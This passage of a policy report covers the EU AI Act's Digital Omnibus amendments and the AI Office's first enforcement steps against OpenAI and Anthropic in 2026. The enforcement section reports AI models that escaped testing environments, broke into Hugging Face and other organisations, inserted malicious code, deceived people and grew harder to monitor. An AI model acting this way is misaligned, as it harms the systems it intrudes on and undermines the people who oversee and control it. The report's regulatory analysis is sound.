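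The last two columns differ mainly in the start date. Under the Commission's plan, the high-risk rules would have begun only once companies had the means to comply, so nobody could have known the date in advance. SCL's *European Commission issues much anticipated Digital Omnibus* (2025) warned that this uncertainty could make the rules more complex. Parliament and the member states chose fixed dates, so the rules will start in December 2027 even if the standards are late again. The final law still describes the standards as delayed and directs the Commission to have them, or other support, in place "in due time".

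A provider can decide that its system is not high-risk even though it is used in a high-risk area, for example because it performs only a narrow preparatory task. The Commission proposed that providers should no longer have to register such systems in a public EU database. The legislators kept the registration requirement but shortened the form.

A company that sells software for ranking job applicants, for example, expected to comply by 2 August 2026 because recruitment is an Annex III area. From November 2025 it knew that the deadline would probably move, but it could not rely on the delay until the amending law was in force. Under the Commission's version, the rules would have applied from 1 September 2027 if the Commission had declared the standards ready on 1 March 2027. The final law gives the company until 2 December 2027, 16 months longer than the original Act.

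High-risk AI systems that go on sale before 2 December 2027 will have to meet the high-risk rules only if their design later changes significantly. The original Act had the same exemption for systems sold before August 2026, so the delay extends it to another 16 months of new products. Companies update software often, so the exemption may end quickly in practice. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

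The maximum fine also depends on the company's size. For most breaches, a large company risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For a small mid-cap, a category for firms with up to 750 employees, the limit is now the lower of the two. A small mid-cap with a turnover of €100 million would face at most €3 million instead of €15 million.

Job applicants have to wait longer for the Act's protection against poor data and decisions made without human supervision, although discrimination and data protection law already cover them. They may benefit sooner from a change that now allows the company, under strict conditions, to process sensitive data such as ethnic origin to find and correct bias in its software.

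### A larger remit for the AI Office

The omnibus also moved some supervision from national authorities to the AI Office, though most comment was about the delay. The Office is now the only supervisor of AI systems built on a GPAI model from the same provider or another company in its group, such as ChatGPT, which OpenAI builds on its own models. If an independent firm builds recruitment software on an OpenAI model, the firm's national authority remains responsible. The Office also supervises AI systems that form part of a very large platform or search engine (at least 45 million monthly users in the EU).

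As exceptions to the first group, national authorities remain responsible for AI in Annex I products, critical infrastructure and the courts, and for certain systems provided by police, border authorities and financial institutions.

The Commission had wanted to define the Office's powers over these systems later, in an implementing act. Parliament and the member states wrote them into the law instead, though legally they remain the Commission's powers. The Office can demand information, enter and seal business premises, copy records and question staff. It can also accept binding commitments from a company, order changes, impose fines, and add daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover until the company complies. A national authority that suspects a breach can ask the Office to act, and the Office must say within four months whether it will.

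The European Commission estimated in its proposal that the new tasks would require 53 full-time staff, 15 of them moved from other work. This is a large addition, as Virkkunen had expected the Office to have 130 staff in 2025. The final law requires "adequate resources" for the Office but leaves the amount to the annual budget. The Office's larger remit makes it harder to describe the omnibus simply as deregulation. It also adds to the tension between the Commission's enforcement and trade roles.

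### The negotiations

Virkkunen discussed the wider digital package with Parliament's industry committee on 3 December 2025. In *MEPs prepare ground for delicate debate on digital simplification 'omnibus'*, Agence Europe expected the debate to be "long, difficult and potentially explosive". Ermert's *Digital "Omnibus"* reported that almost all political groups criticised the proposals at a later meeting and warned against weakening protections in favour of large technology companies. The part on AI nevertheless moved quickly, and Parliament adopted its negotiating position on 26 March 2026 by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions.

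Parliament demanded fixed dates for the sake of "predictability and legal certainty" (PubAffairs Bruxelles, *Artificial Intelligence Act*). It also insisted that companies still be required to improve their staff's AI literacy (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*).

That winter, a scandal over Grok, the AI tool on X, led to a new ban that the Commission had not proposed. Users had created sexual images of women and children without consent. Virkkunen told Parliament on 20 January that the EU already had "a very strong legal toolbox" against such images, but that the Commission would consider an explicit ban in the AI Act (speech reproduced on the website of the German party Partei des Fortschritts). Parliament then added a ban on "nudification" apps to its position. Michael McNamara, one of its two lead negotiators, called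 the ban "something that our citizens expect" (European Parliament's *MEPs support postponement of certain rules on artificial intelligence*).

Negotiators had expected a deal in late April, but disagreement over AI in regulated products delayed it (Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI*). Parliament wanted lighter AI Act duties for products already covered by their own safety laws, such as medical devices and toys, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*.

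The negotiators reached an agreement on 6 May, according to the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), and the Commission announced it the next day. Under the compromise, the high-risk requirements no longer apply directly to machinery, and the Commission must write equivalent ones into the machinery law by August 2028. The AI Act still applies to medical devices, toys and most of the other products in dispute. However, the negotiators left part of that dispute to the Commission, which must specify by August 2027 where existing product laws protect people equally well, so that it can limit the AI Act's duties there.

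The nudification ban covers realistic intimate or sexually explicit images, video and audio of identifiable people who have not consented. A parallel ban covers child sexual abuse material. Nobody may sell an AI system intended to produce either kind of material. Providers of other systems break the law if users can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such material and the system lacks reasonable safeguards. Both bans apply from 2 December 2026. Because Grok is part of a very large platform, the AI Office is responsible for enforcing the bans against it.

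Parliament approved the final text on 16 June and the Council on 29 June. It appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July, which Garrigues' *AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published* described as "at the very last minute".

### Objections and replies

Critics said the Commission was weakening a law that had barely begun to apply. Agustín Reyna, head of the consumer organisation BEUC, told Armangau that the proposal was "deregulation almost to the exclusive benefit of Big Tech". Peter Norwood of Finance Watch, a group that campaigns on financial regulation, feared a biased model could deny someone a loan without their knowledge. Michael O'Flaherty, Human Rights Commissioner at the Council of Europe, had warned in Lisbon against discarding the law's "core protective elements", Kroet reported.

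On the day of the proposal, a Commission official answered that "simplification is not deregulation," in a Reuters story republished as IENE's *EU to Delay 'High Risk' AI Rules Until 2027* (2025). Virkkunen had told Kroet that the Commission remained "very committed to the main principles" of the Act. The proposal likewise argued that the Act's effect on fundamental rights would not change because the requirements for high-risk systems would stay the same. That is largely true of systems the Act eventually covers, but the requirements do not protect people whom an AI system assesses before December 2027 or whom an exempt system assesses afterwards.

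Critics also complained that the Commission had acted in haste. It published no impact assessment, the study that normally compares the options for a new law. Before the proposal, IAPP reported, the German Social Democrat Birgit Sippel had already criticised the Commission for proposing laws without such assessments and then having to repair them. The Commission said that the amendments were "technical in nature" and that there were "no policy options that could meaningfully be tested". It pointed to its consultations, including a call for evidence that drew 513 responses, and estimated that the amendments would save €297 million to €433 million.

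The claim that there were no options to compare is unconvincing, since the legislators chose different options for the start dates, staff training and registration. The haste is easier to defend, because without a new law by August 2026, companies would have faced the high-risk rules without standards. But the Commission had known about the delay in the standards since April 2025 and could have proposed a postponement earlier.

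The remaining objection was to industry's influence. O'Flaherty urged the Commission not to give in to "the very heavy tech lobby". The Trump administration had also threatened tariffs on countries whose technology rules hit American companies. Asked about American pressure, Regnier said it was not for a third country to decide how the EU makes its laws. In *Digital Omnibus proposals* (2025), the employers' federation BusinessEurope called the package "democratic responsiveness" to European companies.

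Industry got much of what it had asked for, but the result does not show which companies had the most influence, because American technology firms, European manufacturers and member states had all wanted a delay. The lobby group CCIA also wanted the Commission to raise the computing threshold for systemic risk. The omnibus left that threshold and the main duties of GPAI providers unchanged.

### Apply AI and technological sovereignty

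Virkkunen continued her industrial programme alongside the omnibus. In October 2025 the Commission published the Apply AI Strategy that von der Leyen had requested in the mission letter. It encourages companies and public bodies to consider AI first when solving problems, and it set up the Apply AI Alliance, a forum for developers and users. The AI Office's Service Desk for companies, planned for July, also opened that autumn. The tech sovereignty package of June 2026 was part of the same effort to strengthen Europe's own technology industry. That month, at a conference in Rio de Janeiro, Virkkunen indicated that the EU was unlikely to buy stakes in AI companies, an idea the Trump administration was considering. Axios' *5 takeaways from Europe's tech chief on AI* (2026) described her aim as greater competitiveness without weaker rules, four days before Parliament's final vote to postpone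 the high-risk rules.

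## August to December 2026: the first use of enforcement powers

The Commission could enforce the rules for GPAI models from 2 August 2026, a date the AI omnibus did not change. By early December it had used only the mildest of its new powers, the request for information, but it was reportedly preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic.

### The powers and who decides

Under Article 88 of the AI Act, the Commission must entrust the supervision of general-purpose AI (GPAI) providers to the AI Office. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes the Office's powers as designed to escalate and backed by fines.

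| Step | Who decides | Condition | What the provider faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request for information (Article 91) | Commission, through the AI Office | The Commission needs the information for its supervision | Handing over documents and answering questions |
| Evaluation of the model (Article 92) | AI Office, after consulting the member states' AI Board; the Commission demands access and appoints outside experts | The provider's information is insufficient, or the Office is investigating a systemic risk | Opening the model to testers |
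| Corrective measures (Article 93) | Commission | For measures against a systemic risk, an evaluation must first have raised "serious and substantiated concern" | Complying with a duty or reducing a risk |
| Restriction of market access (Article 93) | Commission | "Where necessary and appropriate" | Limiting the model's availability, withdrawing it or recalling it |
| Fine (Article 101) | Commission | An intentional or negligent breach | Up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

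"The Commission" can mean different people here. The Office's officials send the requests for information, while the College of Commissioners, not Virkkunen alone, normally decides on fines.

Before August, the Office held "technical compliance dialogues" with providers, and according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, these remain its first choice. It may use its formal powers when the dialogues are not enough. A formal request puts more pressure on a company. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, noted that the Commission can fine a provider just for refusing to answer one, wherever the provider is based.

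For an evaluation, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the European Commission demand the source code, the model's weights (the numbers, set during training, that determine how the model behaves) and access to the computers that host it. The provider may have to give the testers every level of access that its own employees have, and to switch off any logging that would record what the testers do. The Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts that advises the Office, can prompt an evaluation by sending the Office a "qualified alert" about a model, which requires a simple majority. The Office then has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers, according to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that works on AI risk.

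Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, a provider can offer to reduce a systemic risk, and the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter. Christoph compares this to the commitments companies give in EU competition cases. If the Commission wants to impose a fine instead, it must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. Christoph puts the maximum fine for Alphabet, Google's parent company, at more than €9 billion.

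The Commission does not have to take every step in order. It can fine a provider for breaching the Act without first testing the model or ordering a remedy. In urgent cases, it can keep a model off the market before opening proceedings if there is a risk of serious damage and the provider appears at first sight to have broken the rules. How quickly the Commission escalates therefore depends more on its judgement than on the procedure.

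### From the first requests to possible investigations

Enforcement began just after two accidents became public. In July, OpenAI models escaped a testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. On 31 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during tests.

When the powers took effect, Virkkunen warned that the most advanced models "create risks on an entirely new scale", according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Although this emphasis on danger was newer, she also repeated her usual argument that the Act protected the public while giving innovators legal certainty.

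The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that they were titled "Simple request for information" but were less simple than that suggests. The Office also asked providers of models with systemic risk about their additional duties. Mätzler had found the Office "very cooperative" before August and took the requests as a sign that it now expected companies to be ready.

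*Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that the requests asked how providers protect their models, whether they allow independent outside testing, and how they monitor models after release. It links to an Agence Europe report that there were more than 30 recipients. The Commission separately pressed providers that had not published summaries of their training data. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute called this "a necessary first step" but said that requests alone could not enforce the Act.

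In October, the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests about the accidents. Both companies had handed over documents voluntarily, but the Office judged the documents insufficient (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). Euronews reported on 14 October that the Commission was investigating the two companies (*EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026).

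Virkkunen confirmed the same day, in a speech at a summit in Dublin, that the Office had "started enforcing these rules", but named no company. She added that "AI must remain under human direction, oversight and control" and that the Commission was ready to take "all necessary steps" to make companies comply. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) quotes both statements from Euronews.

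She had met the Scientific Panel five days earlier. Its members told her that leading laboratories were building ever more powerful models with inadequate security and safety practices, and that many incidents might go unreported. Soares reports that the Commission had acknowledged one recent case, in which OpenAI failed to file a report required by the Act about an accident in May involving RubyGems, a service that distributes software. The duty to report already applied in May, although the Commission could not yet enforce it.

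In November the Commission sent both companies further questions about how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) attributes these details to the news outlet Rapporteur, which got them from a Commission spokesperson. The questions covered the companies' general ability to control their models as well as the two summer incidents.

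Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission could open formal investigations into OpenAI and Anthropic that month, or in January if the decision slipped. A spokesperson replied that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the companies' answers. The position had not changed by 6 December, when *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarised the Bloomberg report. The spokesperson confirmed that the requests had been sent, which Virkkunen had left unclear in Dublin, but neither confirmed nor denied that the Commission planned to open investigations.

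Opening proceedings would mean that the Commission was considering a fine, not that it had found a breach, and it could still close the case without one. Even before proceedings open, each request restarts the five-year period within which the Commission must impose any fine, up to a normal maximum of ten years.

### The research exemption

Any case against the two companies would have to address the Act's research exemption. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 92* reproduces the Act's definition of a GPAI model, which excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before they go on the market. Both summer incidents happened during testing.

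Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing. Scannell said that lawmakers never envisaged agents escaping from tests, and that it would be "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escape as the company putting the agent into service. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, was less certain. Gori said that the Act is product legislation, built around the moment when a company puts something on the market, and that experts have no clear consensus on models still in testing.

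A Commission official conceded part of the point, telling Euronews anonymously, "We won't enforce in the testing phase." But the official argued that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face incident. That incident also affected customers in the EU, and the Commission compares it to a virus escaping from a laboratory. The comparison shows why a regulator would want to act, but not that the law allows it. The definition depends on whether the provider has put the model on the market, and a model can harm people in the EU even if the provider has not.

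A stronger argument is that a provider breaks the law by failing to assess and reduce risks beforehand, and that an escape is evidence of the breach. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Commission had told Soares in September that providers must assess and reduce systemic risks "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with its main training run. This argument is hard to reconcile with the official's promise not to enforce during testing, unless the Commission means that the duties apply throughout but that it will act only after an escape.

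The lifecycle argument is strongest for models that a company sells, or later sells, in the EU. It is less certain for models that never leave the company. Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that even these may fall under the Act. This matters because, according to OpenAI's technical report, an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role in the Hugging Face incident.

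OpenAI's flagship model, Sol, also took part, according to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*. Euronews described the models as not yet on the EU market. If Sol was already on sale there, the exclusion in the definition would not cover it, and the Commission could have a case over Sol even if it had none over the internal model.

Even if the Act applies, some remedies may not help. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that restricting market access is one of the strongest tools, but that a provider can say it has fixed the fault or moved to another model. Withdrawing a model from sale also has no effect if the company never sold it. Pandit suggested that regulators clarify what else they could require, such as cutting a model's internet access until the provider has solved its safety problems.

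Pandit also proposed checking whether companies keep the promises they made in the GPAI Code. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the Code, committing to reassess risks after serious incidents and to report cyber incidents. These commitments would give the Office a clearer standard for judging their conduct. But the Code is voluntary, so a fine would still depend on the Act's scope.

### Staff and pace

The Next Web reported that the unit that evaluates the most advanced models had 36 people in late July. *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) then reported that the AI Office was gaining 38 more people. Two months after the July count, *The New York Times* counted about 40 people in the AI safety unit, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). The unit would have roughly doubled if all 38 had joined it, so either most of them went elsewhere in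 the Office or the figure of 38 describes the existing unit.

By any of these counts, the team is small for its task. Christoph cites the think tank Pour Demain's recommendation that at least 160 people supervise GPAI models by 2030. On 18 May, five members of Parliament from several groups, including Brando Benifei and Axel Voss, wrote to the Commission that the Office's resources did not appear to match "the scale and complexity" of its tasks.

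The Next Web reported that the Office and its outside evaluators had also struggled for months to get access to some frontier models, including Anthropic's Mythos. From August the Commission could compel access, but it still needed people able to use that access.

In July Benifei complained about the Hugging Face incident, saying "we learned of it from a corporate blog". In September he told Soares that the Office had the legal powers it needed, and that the Commission had to give it the political backing, money and expertise to use them.

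Voss's criticism was more awkward for the Commission because he is an ally of von der Leyen and belongs to her party, the German CDU. He said on a POLITICO podcast that the Commission's working methods did not suit such a fast-changing technology and that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like. He had opposed the withdrawal of the AI Liability Directive, and he also thought the Commission had neglected AI liability since the start of its term.

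Campaigners asked for a firmer approach in two open letters. In July, think tanks, members of Parliament and dozens of AI experts urged the Office to use its powers as soon as concerns arose. In November, the research and advocacy groups The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain wrote to the European Council, where the EU's national leaders meet. Two members of Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell, a prominent AI scientist, joined them. They wanted the Commission to follow its requests with evaluations and, where necessary, removal from the market and fines. They also pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check them.

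The Commission's replies dealt more with its powers than with its capacity. In September a spokesperson said the EU already had "everything in place" to enforce security safeguards, but this was a response to a proposal from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to slow AI development, not to complaints about staff. The Commission did take some practical steps. Its *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists a Scientific Panel of 60 experts, a lead scientific adviser from Oxford, Alessandro Abate, and confidential channels for whistleblowers and for companies that build on GPAI models. The Commission had also promised a plan for structured access to frontier models.

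The criticism of staffing is better supported than the criticism of pace. The AI Office sent its first requests three weeks after gaining its powers, and a formal investigation in December would come after four months. Christoph points out that under the DSA the Commission opened proceedings against X within months but fined nobody in the first year. The comparison is partly unfavourable to the AI Office, because GPAI providers had already had a year to comply and the Office had held talks with them for a year. But the DSA team was larger and drew on long experience in competition cases, so the AI Office was working at a similar speed with fewer people.

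*The New York Times* reported in September that von der Leyen and her Commissioners, who oversee the Office, were also undecided about stepping up regulation, because acting without other countries could do economic and geopolitical harm.

### An international agreement

At the RAID Conference in September, Virkkunen promised to keep seeking an international agreement on AI security despite American resistance, according to a POLITICO report that Uuk summarises. She acknowledged that the US government opposed international regulation because it feared it would harm innovation. But she argued, much as she had for the AI Act, that innovation-friendly regulation builds the trust on which innovation depends. She cited AI agents that had escaped their environments, inserted malicious code and deceived people that summer.

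By then the EU had backed an initiative by Finland and Norway, which 20 other countries signed, for an international body to monitor AI safety. President Trump had dismissed the existential risks of AI as a "hoax". Virkkunen said talks were under way in forums such as the G7 and called for closer cooperation among national AI safety organisations. She said the EU would keep enforcing its own rules in the meantime.

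An agreement could cover tests that companies run outside the EU before they sell a model, which is where the Act's reach is most doubtful. It would be much less useful without the United States, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are based. The *Financial Times* reported in November that the EU was renewing its efforts after the Democrats had won both chambers of Congress. Virkkunen told the newspaper that Brussels was working through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations. She said incidents like the one at Hugging Face often crossed borders and were likely to happen again. Von der Leyen saw an opportunity to discuss global rules with the new Congress, but said it would take time.
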